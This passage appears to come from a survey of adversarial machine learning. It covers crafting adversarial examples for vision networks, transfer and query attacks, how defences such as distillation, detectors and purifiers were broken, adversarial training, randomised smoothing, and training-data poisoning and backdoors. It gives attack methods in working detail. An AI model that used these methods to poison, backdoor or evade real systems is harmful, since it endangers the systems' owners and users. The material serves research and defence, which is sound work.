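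| Handwritten digits, 4 and 0 | 1,404 | 0.03 | 10.8 | 17% |
| Census income | 80,136 | 87 | 2,542 | 33% |
| Loan applications | 11,200 | 111 | 3,548 | 93% |
| Tweets, word features | 18,000 | 7.7 | 4,256 | 100% |

The upper bound averaged between about 1% and 31% of the training labels. In one case, flipping two labels was enough for a linear classifier to misclassify a handwritten 0 as a 4. But retraining often did not produce such a classifier, especially on the digits, where the upper bound was lowest. The lower bound averaged less than one flip on 11 of the 15 data sets, so it is of little use for most inputs.

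A high lower bound does not prove that an SVM is safe either. The definition requires a classifier that fits every label after the flips, but an SVM can misclassify some training points. When no straight boundary separates the data, the count therefore includes points that the SVM would have got wrong anyway. An earlier method, which needs to know the victim's model and loss function, found much smaller sets of flips on some data. For film-review sentences with word features, it needed 67 flips on average, compared with an upper bound of 1,758, but its flips produced the desired label 61% of the time, compared with 99%.

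Gupta and colleagues also tested whether Paudice's nearest-neighbour correction makes targeted attacks harder. The correction raised average robustness on 2 of the 15 data sets and lowered it on the other 13.

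## How are inputs crafted to fool a neural network?

An attacker can change a photograph too slightly for anyone to notice and still make a neural network misclassify it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* using AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs. They altered pictures that AlexNet had classified correctly, and it then classified every example shown in the paper as an ostrich. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, or less than 2 of 255 grey levels.

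Szegedy and colleagues called these altered inputs adversarial examples, but Biggio and Roli trace the idea to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Lowd and Meek, got spam past linear filters with a few changes that left the message readable. The gradient attack on SVMs also dates from 2013. Researchers were surprised that such accurate networks could fail after such tiny changes, and that the same altered image often fooled a second network.

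Random noise causes far fewer errors than crafted changes do. For a small network that classified handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues found crafted changes with an average size of 0.058 that made it misclassify every training image. Random noise five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them.

Their method looks for the smallest change r that moves an image x into a chosen wrong class l. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised

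c‖r‖ + L(x + r, l)

where L is the loss for class l, and tried different values of c. Each image needs its own lengthy optimisation, so researchers soon looked for something faster.

### One step along the gradient

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* introduced the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the correct class and ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel. The attacker computes the input gradient once, then moves each pixel up or down by ε, whichever raises the loss. For a linear model, no other change within this limit raises the loss more, by the dual-norm argument used earlier for SVMs. For a network, the method approximates the loss as linear over the whole step.

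With ε = 0.25, the attack raised the error of a digit-recognition network from about 1% to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The error of a linear classifier that separated 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99%.

The attack works because many small changes add up. Take a linear unit with 150,528 inputs, the number of values in a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, and an average absolute weight of 0.01. If every input moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the output, the output shifts by

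150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts this output into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an opposite shift of the same size lowers a probability of 95% to 5%. Changes of 1/255 in random directions mostly cancel out, and typically shift the output by only about 0.015 if every weight has an absolute value of 0.01.

### Many small steps

A single large step can overshoot. Suppose an invented network has one input and the score

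g(x) = max(0, x + 0.4) + max(0, −x − 0.4) − 0.1

and classifies the input correctly when g is positive. At x = 0 the score is 0.3, and the gradient tells the attacker to move left. With a budget of 1, the gradient-sign attack jumps to x = −1, where the score is 0.5, so the attack has made the network's answer safer. An attacker who takes steps of 0.1 reaches x = −0.4 after four steps. The score there is −0.1, and the network gets the input wrong.

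Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes such small steps, like the attack on SVMs, but uses only the sign of the gradient:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The step size is α, and Π brings the result back within the budget. Attackers often run PGD from several random starting points, because a network's loss has many local maxima.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD on individual images from 100,000 random points within the budget. The runs ended at many different maxima, about as far apart as random points, but with very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack based only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their evidence does not rule out rare inputs with a much higher loss that a gradient search would miss.

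### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the search for the smallest change. For straight-line distance, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest score of any other class − score of the target class, −κ)

The scores, also called logits, are the network's outputs before it converts them into probabilities. If an image of a 7 scores 9 for "7" and 6 for "1", and the attacker wants a "1", then f is 9 − 6 = 3. It reaches zero when the scores are equal. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing by changing the image further, but with κ = 5, f keeps falling until "1" leads by 5.

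Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f, and the best produced changes about a third the size of the worst. With some versions, no single value of c worked throughout the search. For one of them, the gradient averaged about one-millionth near the original image but one-half near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search then drove it quickly towards the target class without limiting the size of the change.

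To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w, which can take any value. Carlini and Wagner found c by binary search, with 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each. They also checked that the attack still worked after pixel values were rounded to whole grey levels, because rounding can undo very small changes. In one extreme case, they made an ImageNet classifier fail by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

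| Attack | What it optimises | Gradient calculations per image | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign | A straight-line approximation of the loss, within a fixed budget | 1 | Quick tests, cheap examples for training |
| PGD | The loss itself, within a fixed budget | Typically tens or more, times the number of restarts | Measuring accuracy at a stated budget |
| Carlini–Wagner | The size of the change, subject to reaching the target class | Up to 200,000 in the tests above | Measuring how close the nearest error is |

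All three attacks need the network's gradients, so they are white-box attacks unless the attacker computes them on a surrogate.

### Why do such small changes work?

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy tiny pockets that ordinary test data almost never falls into, scattered among normal inputs like the rational numbers among the reals. Later evidence counts against this. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* moved away from an image in the gradient-sign direction and found that the errors continued over a wide range of distances. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites a finding that adversarial examples form dense regions.

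The 2014 paper argued instead that networks are too linear. Designers favour components such as rectified linear units because nearly linear models are easier to train, but small changes to the input can add up in these models. To test this explanation, the researchers gave adversarial examples made for a deep network to two simpler models. When a linear classifier also got an example wrong, its answer matched the deep network's 84.6% of the time. The equivalent figure was 54.3% for a radial basis function network, which responds only near learned points, much as a Gaussian SVM does. In further support, Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's score rose in nearly a straight line between an original image and its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9.

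But a network of rectified units consists of many linear pieces, and if the linear explanation is right, an image and its adversarial version should lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they lie on different pieces, and that the network is less linear in the gradient-sign direction than in a random one. Mądry and colleagues also found changes that fooled the network even though they pointed against the gradient at the original image. A score can rise fairly steadily across many pieces, so these results do not contradict Carlini and Wagner's. They do suggest that linearity is a better explanation of why the quick attack works than of why adversarial examples exist.

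Another explanation is the large number of inputs, because changes to each can add up, as in the sum above. The contrast between crafted changes and random noise supports this explanation, since only coordinated changes add up. Depth may amplify the effect. Szegedy and colleagues calculated the most that each of AlexNet's eight main layers could magnify a change, and these limits multiply to about 790,000. Real images may not reach this upper limit.

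However, high dimension alone is not enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Enlarging an image to four times as many pixels does not necessarily make a linear classifier easier to attack, because each weight can shrink to a quarter of its size. Penalizing large weights during training can also make a network harder to attack without changing the number of inputs.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) argued that networks can be fooled because images contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not use, and small changes can alter these patterns. To test this, they changed images slightly so that a network assigned them to another class, labelled them with that class and trained a new network on them. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary test images far better than chance. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in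 the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) points out that this would also explain transfer, because different models trained for the same task could learn the same patterns. The experiment shows that some adversarial changes contain useful patterns, but not that all of them do.

### Attacks without access to the network

An attacker who cannot compute gradients may still be able to send inputs and see the outputs. If the system returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores. If raising one pixel value by 0.01 gives a score of 0.72 and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.69, the slope for that value is about (0.72 − 0.69)/0.02 = 1.5. Estimating the full gradient this way for a 224 × 224 colour image would take 301,056 queries, two for each value. Score-based attacks therefore change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the results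 into a rougher estimate.

If the system returns only its decision, small changes to an input usually don't change the output. A decision-based attack can start from an image that the system already classifies differently from the original, such as a picture of something else, and move it towards the original. The attacker repeatedly tests the midpoint between an image on each side of the decision boundary, which can locate the boundary on the line between the first two images to within a thousandth of the line's length in 10 queries. The attacker then tries small random changes near the boundary to learn which way it slopes, moves along it towards the original and repeats the process.

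*Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* points out that query attacks often need thousands of queries per adversarial example, so an operator can hinder them by limiting the request rate. A transfer attack avoids this limit because the attacker does the computation on a surrogate model.

The attacker can also train the surrogate with few queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, began with 100 digit images and asked the target to label them. They trained a surrogate on these labels, shifted each image in a direction to which the surrogate was sensitive, had the target label the new images and trained again. After three rounds and 800 queries, they used a logistic regression surrogate to attack digit classifiers that they had trained on Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the resulting images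 and Google's misclassified 88.94%. These rates are weak evidence of how well a subtle attack would transfer to a deep network, because the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its full range, which is easy to see, and Amazon's classifier was itself a logistic regression model.

### Transfer between SVMs and neural networks

Papernot and colleagues also compared transfer between different kinds of model, each trained on the same 50,000 digit images. A linear SVM misclassified 91.43% of the adversarial examples made for logistic regression, which is unsurprising because both models draw flat boundaries. The neural network was the hardest to fool, misclassifying between 0.82% and 38.27% of the examples, depending on the model used to make them. A majority vote of five different classifiers still misclassified 44.14% of the examples made for logistic regression.

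In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) investigated what makes transfer succeed. They trained targets to tell 8s from 9s on 5,900 images, and trained surrogates on 5,900 different images without querying the targets. The table shows the targets' error rates when the attacker could move an image by a straight-line distance of 2, equivalent to turning four pixels from black to white. Without an attack, every target's error rate was 3% or less.

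| Model used to craft the attack | Linear SVM, C = 100 | Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | Gaussian SVM, C = 1 | Network, unregularised | Network, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM, C = 100 | 27% | 11% | 6% | 12% | 12% |
| Linear SVM, C = 0.01 | 80% | 70% | 50% | 68% | 59% |
| Gaussian SVM, C = 1 | 76% | 66% | 53% | 69% | 60% |
| Network, unregularised | 65% | 49% | 33% | 60% | 46% |
| Network, regularised | 75% | 63% | 47% | 67% | 58% |
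| The target itself (white-box) | 100% | 79% | 66% | 90% | 73% |

Attacks transferred in both directions between SVMs and neural networks, and the surrogate's regularisation mattered more than its type. A strongly regularised linear SVM was a better surrogate for either network than an unregularised network was. The linear SVM with C = 100 was a poor surrogate even for an SVM with the same settings, because an SVM with so little regularisation fits peculiarities of its own training images. An attack on it therefore exploits weights that other models do not share.

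Demontis and colleagues explain this with a formula. If the loss is roughly linear and the budget ε limits straight-line distance, an attack computed on a surrogate raises the target's loss by about

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. A white-box attack has cos θ = 1. Against the unregularised network, the cosine averaged 0.67 for the SVM with C = 0.01 and 0.28 for the one with C = 100. If the white-box attack raised the loss by 2, the formula would predict increases of about 1.3 and 0.6.

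The length of the target's gradient explains why regularised targets were harder to fool than unregularised ones of the same type. A third factor is how much the surrogate's loss changes when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data. If the loss changes a lot, the attack may end at a maximum that the target's loss does not have.

Predictive patterns in the data cannot fully explain these results. The two linear SVMs learned from the same images, but attacks crafted on them fooled the unregularised network 12% and 68% of the time.

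Larger changes also make an attack more likely to transfer to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on one half of a digit dataset and a third on the other half. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced error rates of 26.2% in the second and 5.9% in the third. Enlarging the changes by about half raised these rates to 98% and 43%, while random noise of that size produced error rates below 3%. An attacker who wants an attack to transfer should therefore use the whole budget, or a large κ in the Carlini–Wagner attack, rather than stop just past the surrogate's decision boundary.

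The attacker needs suitable data more than a large amount of it. With a fifth as many images to train the surrogate, the error that attacks crafted on the SVM with C = 0.01 caused in the unregularised network fell only from 68% to 63%. When Papernot and colleagues trained SVM surrogates through queries, the surrogates agreed with a neural network on only 11.98% of test digits, barely better than guessing among ten classes. Their method of generating new images for SVMs probably caused this failure, since Demontis and colleagues trained effective SVM surrogates on real images.

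In both studies, the surrogate and target data came from the same collection. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* argues that this common practice has probably made transfer look easier than it would be for an attacker without access to the target's data.

### Current vision models

In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) report that small changes to pixels can systematically fool state-of-the-art models. In their illustration, the network VGG-19 identifies a robin with 98.23% confidence, then misclassifies it after a gradient-sign attack that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255. VGG-19 dates from 2014, so the example is little evidence of how much change a newer model can withstand.

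The survey shows that attackers have more options than they had in 2013. They can print patterns that still work when a camera photographs them, or change a model's internal representation of an image instead of its individual pixels. Changes to the internal representation often transfer better between models. Theorists are still studying why the original attacks work. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) argues that vulnerability to small perturbations is typical of convolutional networks, the design behind AlexNet and many later vision systems.

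## Which defences of neural networks against crafted inputs hold up?

Most published defences of neural networks have failed against attacks designed specifically for them. Two have held up better: adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, and randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions for noisy copies of each input. Both require a lot of computation, lower accuracy on ordinary inputs and protect only against small changes of a specified kind.

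### How defensive distillation hid the gradient

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed training a network on the output of another network of the same size. Both networks divide their scores by a constant T, the temperature, before converting them into probabilities. The first network might give an image an 80% chance of being a 7 and a 20% chance of being a 1, and the second learns to reproduce those probabilities. After training, the defender sets T back to 1.

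Defensive distillation looked effective because it cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits and from 87.89% to 5.11% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also resisted the gradient-sign attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the attacks on distilled networks had failed. Because training divides the scores by T, the network learns scores about T times as large. With T = 100, the average sum of the absolute scores rose from 5.8 to 482.

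Suppose an ordinary network scores the correct class 5 higher than the only other class. The other class then has a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a small but usable gradient. If distillation multiplies every score by 100, the lead becomes 500 and the other class's probability falls to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the loss is then also zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. But this scaling does not move the decision boundary, so the nearest adversarial example is as close as before.

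Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by T again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes to the attack. The modified attack made the distilled network assign 96.4% of digit images to a class of the attacker's choice, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Their smallest-change attack, described in the previous section, succeeded on every image. Varying the temperature from 1 to 100 did not affect how large a change the attack needed. High-confidence adversarial examples computed on an undefended network also transferred to the distilled one. Carlini and Wagner could not explain why the gradient-sign attack still failed after the same division.

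### Two rounds of re-testing

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for the same fault in nine newer defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations. None of the nine had a proof, and all were supposedly secure against a white-box attacker. Seven relied on hidden gradients. New attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the perturbation budgets that the defences' designers had set. The table shows four of them.

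| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy first reported under attack | Accuracy after re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | Jumps in the code | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches or a sample of its pixels | Jumps and randomness | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones | A very long calculation | 46% | 9% |

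The first defence turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually doesn't change this code, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence when computing the network's output, but replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. For defences that change the image only slightly, they could calculate the gradient as if the defence left the image unchanged.

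To attack defences that use randomness, researchers averaged the gradient over many random draws. The designers of the resizing defence had dismissed an attack over a large number of random patterns as computationally impossible.

Some test results can reveal that a defence hides the gradient. When the designers combined the pixel code with adversarial training, their white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while examples transferred from another network reduced it to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those same examples, so the white-box attack must have been faulty. The new attack reduced accuracy to 30%, below that of adversarial training alone. Other warning signs are a one-step attack that beats a many-step one, a random search that succeeds where gradient-based attacks fail, and an attack that sometimes fails even when it can change the input without limit.

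By 2020 nearly all designers were testing their defences with adaptive attacks, which take the defence into account. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them using only well-known techniques. Most were no more robust than an undefended network. In their own tests, many designers had reused an attack built for a different defence, or had maximised a quantity that could rise without bringing the attack closer to success.

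Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences because they illustrated different ideas, so the sample is not random. But they picked them before knowing how each would perform, and they reported the results for all thirteen.

Tramèr and colleagues also argue that no automatic test can replace an attack designed by hand. AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, had already been run on four of the thirteen defences. It only partly succeeded against two of these, which the researchers then broke completely.

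### Detectors and purifiers

A defender can try to detect and reject crafted inputs instead of making the network itself robust. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, a 2026 study of attacks on multimodal AI systems, cites early work in which Carlini and Wagner evaded ten such detectors. A detector gives the attacker a second model to fool, but the attacker can include that model when calculating the crafted input.

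One detector that Tramèr and colleagues tested made two checks. It rejected an input if random noise changed the network's output too much, which suggests the input is close to a decision boundary. It also rejected an input if an attack needed too many steps to change its class, which suggests the input is suspiciously far from a boundary. The designers assumed that no adversarial example could pass both checks.

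Tramèr and colleagues first made an adversarial example that the network misclassified with high confidence. They then searched the line between this example and the original image for a point far enough from the boundary to pass the first check and close enough to pass the second. The defended classifier's accuracy fell to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The detector caught none of the attacks.

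Another defence trained a separate detector for each class on attacked images. Its designers tested it with an attack meant to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although an attacker needs to fool only the detector for the class that the network outputs. Targeting one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%, with the detectors set to reject 5% of ordinary images. The defence kept some robustness, but the accuracy of a variant that used only the detectors fell from 55% to 37%, below that of ordinary adversarial training.

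Purifiers try to remove the attacker's changes before classification. PixelDefend does this with a model of what images normally look like, and Defense-GAN replaces the input with a similar image from an image generator. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator could produce, so even a perfect Defense-GAN would leave them unchanged. The real Defense-GAN was imprecise and sometimes altered them, and the best attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

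More recent purifiers use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The defender adds random noise to the input to try to mask the attacker's changes, and the model then reconstructs a clean image. This method combines randomness with a long calculation, the two features that made earlier purifiers look stronger than they were. A convincing test therefore has to average over the noise and obtain a usable gradient through all the steps. If the attack runs out of memory or uses only one noise sample, high accuracy is weak evidence that the defence works.

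### Adversarial training

The two defences that did not hide their gradients in the 2018 re-test both used adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a minimum over a maximum:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the network's weights, S for the changes within the budget and L for the loss. The inner problem is to find the most damaging permitted change to each training image, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

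One training step on CIFAR-10 goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images and shift each one to a random point within the budget of 8 of 255 grey levels per pixel value.
2. Run seven steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), moving each value by 2 levels at a time.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
4. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then take the next batch.

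In the toy network from the first section, where w = 3, raising x from 2 to 2.1 increased the loss to 1.69. If the attacker can change x by at most 0.1, x = 2.1 is the worst input. The derivative of the loss with respect to w at that input is 2 × 1.3 × 2.1 = 5.46. A training step of 0.01 times this derivative lowers w to 2.945 and the worst-case loss to about 1.4.

For smooth functions, a classical theorem guarantees that the gradient at the worst input gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, because networks with rectified units are not smooth and PGD finds the worst input only approximately, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training.

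The attack used in training has to be strong. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the one-step gradient-sign attack at large budgets, it learned to handle that attack's limited set of changes but had no resistance to PGD. The network also has to be large. A small digit classifier that learned well from ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when they trained it against PGD.

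Madry and colleagues trained neural networks on crafted inputs. Their best CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. It got 45.8% right under a 20-step PGD attack. Athalye and colleagues could not invalidate this result.

### The cost and the leading results

Each step of adversarial training needs several extra passes through the network to compute the attack. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes a training step take nine times as much computation. Their best network, trained on 300 million synthetic images using over 10²¹ arithmetic operations, reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the previous best of 71%.

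They also trained many smaller networks to predict what more computation would achieve. Predicted accuracy on attacked images levels off at about 90%, which is also about what people scored in a small test. Matching people would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. In the remaining tenth of the images, the attack had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted, so a perfect score would require a network to give answers people consider wrong.

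RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the leaderboard's 186 models with ordinary ones. The table shows the most robust model in each of the four categories.

| Images | Largest change allowed | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
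| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 per value | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Straight-line distance 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per value | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per value | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Bunzel's comparison dates from July 2026, but the newest model on the leaderboard was from 2024, so stronger networks may exist that nobody has submitted. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks the network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on CIFAR-10, but the leader in Bunzel's comparison has the same architecture and scores about one point higher.

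These figures apply only to the stated type of change. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing one of them by half its range is within the straight-line budget of 0.5 but is 16 times the per-value limit of 8/255. Changing every value by 8/255 gives a straight-line distance of 1.7, more than three times the straight-line budget. Training a network against one type of change therefore leaves out many of the changes that the other allows. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from the leaderboard against several types of budget and reports an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points.

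### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. An invented example shows how this can happen. Each input has one strong feature that is +1 or −1 and matches the correct class 90% of the time. It also has 10,000 weak features, each of which averages 0.03 in the direction of the correct class. The weak features vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1. Adding them up gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class reverses its average, and the accuracy of the sum falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 90% with or without the attack.

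Bunzel's comparison supports this side in practice. On average, the defended models in each category were 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model, partly because the best ordinary models use better architectures. Comparing models with the same architecture, or a closely related one where no exact match was available, reduces the average gap to 3.5 to 17.5 points. With exact matches only, it is 4.0 to 14.0 points.

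Pang and colleagues, however, argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Some attacked images no longer fit their labels, which gives this argument some support, because the usual definition penalises a network for changing its answer even when it should. The invented example also depends on the strong feature being wrong 10% of the time. If a feature that small changes cannot reverse were always right, robustness and accuracy would not conflict. People recognise most attacked photographs, so photographs must contain fairly reliable features of this kind.

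Better training has also narrowed the accuracy gap between defended and ordinary models on unaltered images. The average accuracy of newly published defended models on unaltered ImageNet photographs rose from 60.3% in 2020 to 77.4% in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved by less than one point. On CIFAR-10, a system that combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one came within 4.3 points of the best ordinary model. In two of Bunzel's categories, a defended model beat the ordinary model it was matched with by 0.4 points.

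Designers should therefore expect current methods to reduce accuracy, but nobody has shown that this loss is unavoidable for natural images. The leaderboard cannot show whether it is, because it covers only what existing methods have achieved. Its comparisons are also imperfect, because about a quarter of the defended CIFAR models used extra training data and Bunzel took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of retraining them.

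### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training comes with no proof of robustness, so a stronger attack might still defeat it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a certified defence that works with any classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

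If the classifier gives the most common class with probability at least p, and p is above one half, no change with a straight-line length below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Raising p to 0.99 gives a radius of 1.16.

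The proof is based on the worst case among all classifiers that give the majority class with probability p, which is one with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, moving the input a distance d towards that boundary lowers the majority class's probability to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ is the normal distribution function. The probability is still 68% at d = 0.4 and reaches 50% at d = 0.64. For any other classifier with the same p, the majority class is at least as probable after a change of the same size. For a linear SVM, smoothing leaves every decision the same, and the certified radius is exactly the distance to the boundary.

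A defender can't calculate p exactly for a neural network, so has to estimate it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the majority class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the lower limit is 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 no certified radius can exceed about 1.9. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds.

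Classifying a photograph without certifying it needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of photographs because the vote was too close. An attacker could mount an availability attack by pushing inputs towards a tie.

The base network has to be trained on noisy images, because it would otherwise handle the copies badly. More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the picture:

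| Certified radius | Noise σ | ImageNet photographs classified correctly and certified | Accuracy with no radius required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change one value by half its range, but spreading the change evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image alters each by only a third of a grey level. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that certified radii are typically smaller than changes that people cannot see.

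Later researchers enlarged the radii by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and used other noise shapes to certify regions that extend further in some directions than in others. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this work and several results showing the limits of smoothing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which Ghiasi and colleagues designed to defeat certified defences. A valid certificate rules out any successful change within its radius, so such an attack has to make larger changes that still escape notice.

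## How does poisoned data corrupt a neural network, and can it be caught?

An attacker who poisons a neural network's training data may want to lower its overall accuracy, cause an error on one chosen input, or plant a backdoor. Owners usually measure accuracy before they use a network, so a general loss is easy to notice. An error on a single chosen photograph hardly changes the test results, and the attacker doesn't need to alter that photograph later. A backdoor makes the network err on any input that carries a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses, but the network works normally on everything else. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal either of the last two attacks, and the defences against them are much less reliable than an accuracy test is against the first.

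### Approximating how a network will respond

Predicting how an SVM responds to a moved training point takes only a small set of equations, because only the coefficients of the points on the margin change. In a neural network, every weight can change, and the equivalent equations assume that training has reached a minimum, though it often stops earlier. Even at a minimum, they would require a second derivative for every pair of weights, or 10¹² numbers for a network with a million weights.

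Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-Gradient Optimization*, differentiated through the training run instead of using the equations. Suppose a network has a single weight w, output wx and squared loss. It starts at w = 1 and takes one training step of size 0.1 on a poisoned point with input 1 and label 0. The gradient is 2, so w falls to 0.8. On a validation point with input 1 and label 1, the loss rises from 0 to 0.04. Differentiating through the training step shows that this loss grows at a rate of 0.16 as the poisoned input increases. Moving that input to 1.1 lowers w to 0.758 and raises the loss to 0.059.

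A real training run has thousands of steps, and storing the weights from each one takes a lot of memory, so back-gradient optimisation reconstructs them by running the training backwards. Ramirez and colleagues describe how Yang and colleagues trained a second network to generate poisoned inputs. It produced them up to 239 times faster than computing each one from the target's gradient.

### Poison with correct labels

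Shafahi and colleagues (2018) avoided the two-level problem altogether. Their attack, called feature collision, looks for an image x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

where f gives the features that the network computes just before its last layer, t is the target image and b is an ordinary image from the class the attacker wants. If t is a dog and b is a fish, x still looks like a fish, but its features are close to those of the dog. A reviewer would agree with the label "fish". A last layer that learns to classify x as a fish will then probably put t on the same side of the boundary.

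This works best if the owner takes a pretrained network and retrains only its last layer. One poisoned image was enough there in all 1,099 attempts with photographs of dogs and fish. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer, the network could learn to separate the features of x and t. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images, each with a faint copy of the target blended in, and succeeded about 60% of the time in a test with birds and dogs. The attacker also has to know the network that computes the features, which is realistic if the owner downloaded it from a public collection.

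### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one and adapts it. The user rejects the network if its accuracy on private validation data is too low. The attacker therefore has to keep that accuracy high while making the network misclassify inputs that contain the attacker's trigger.

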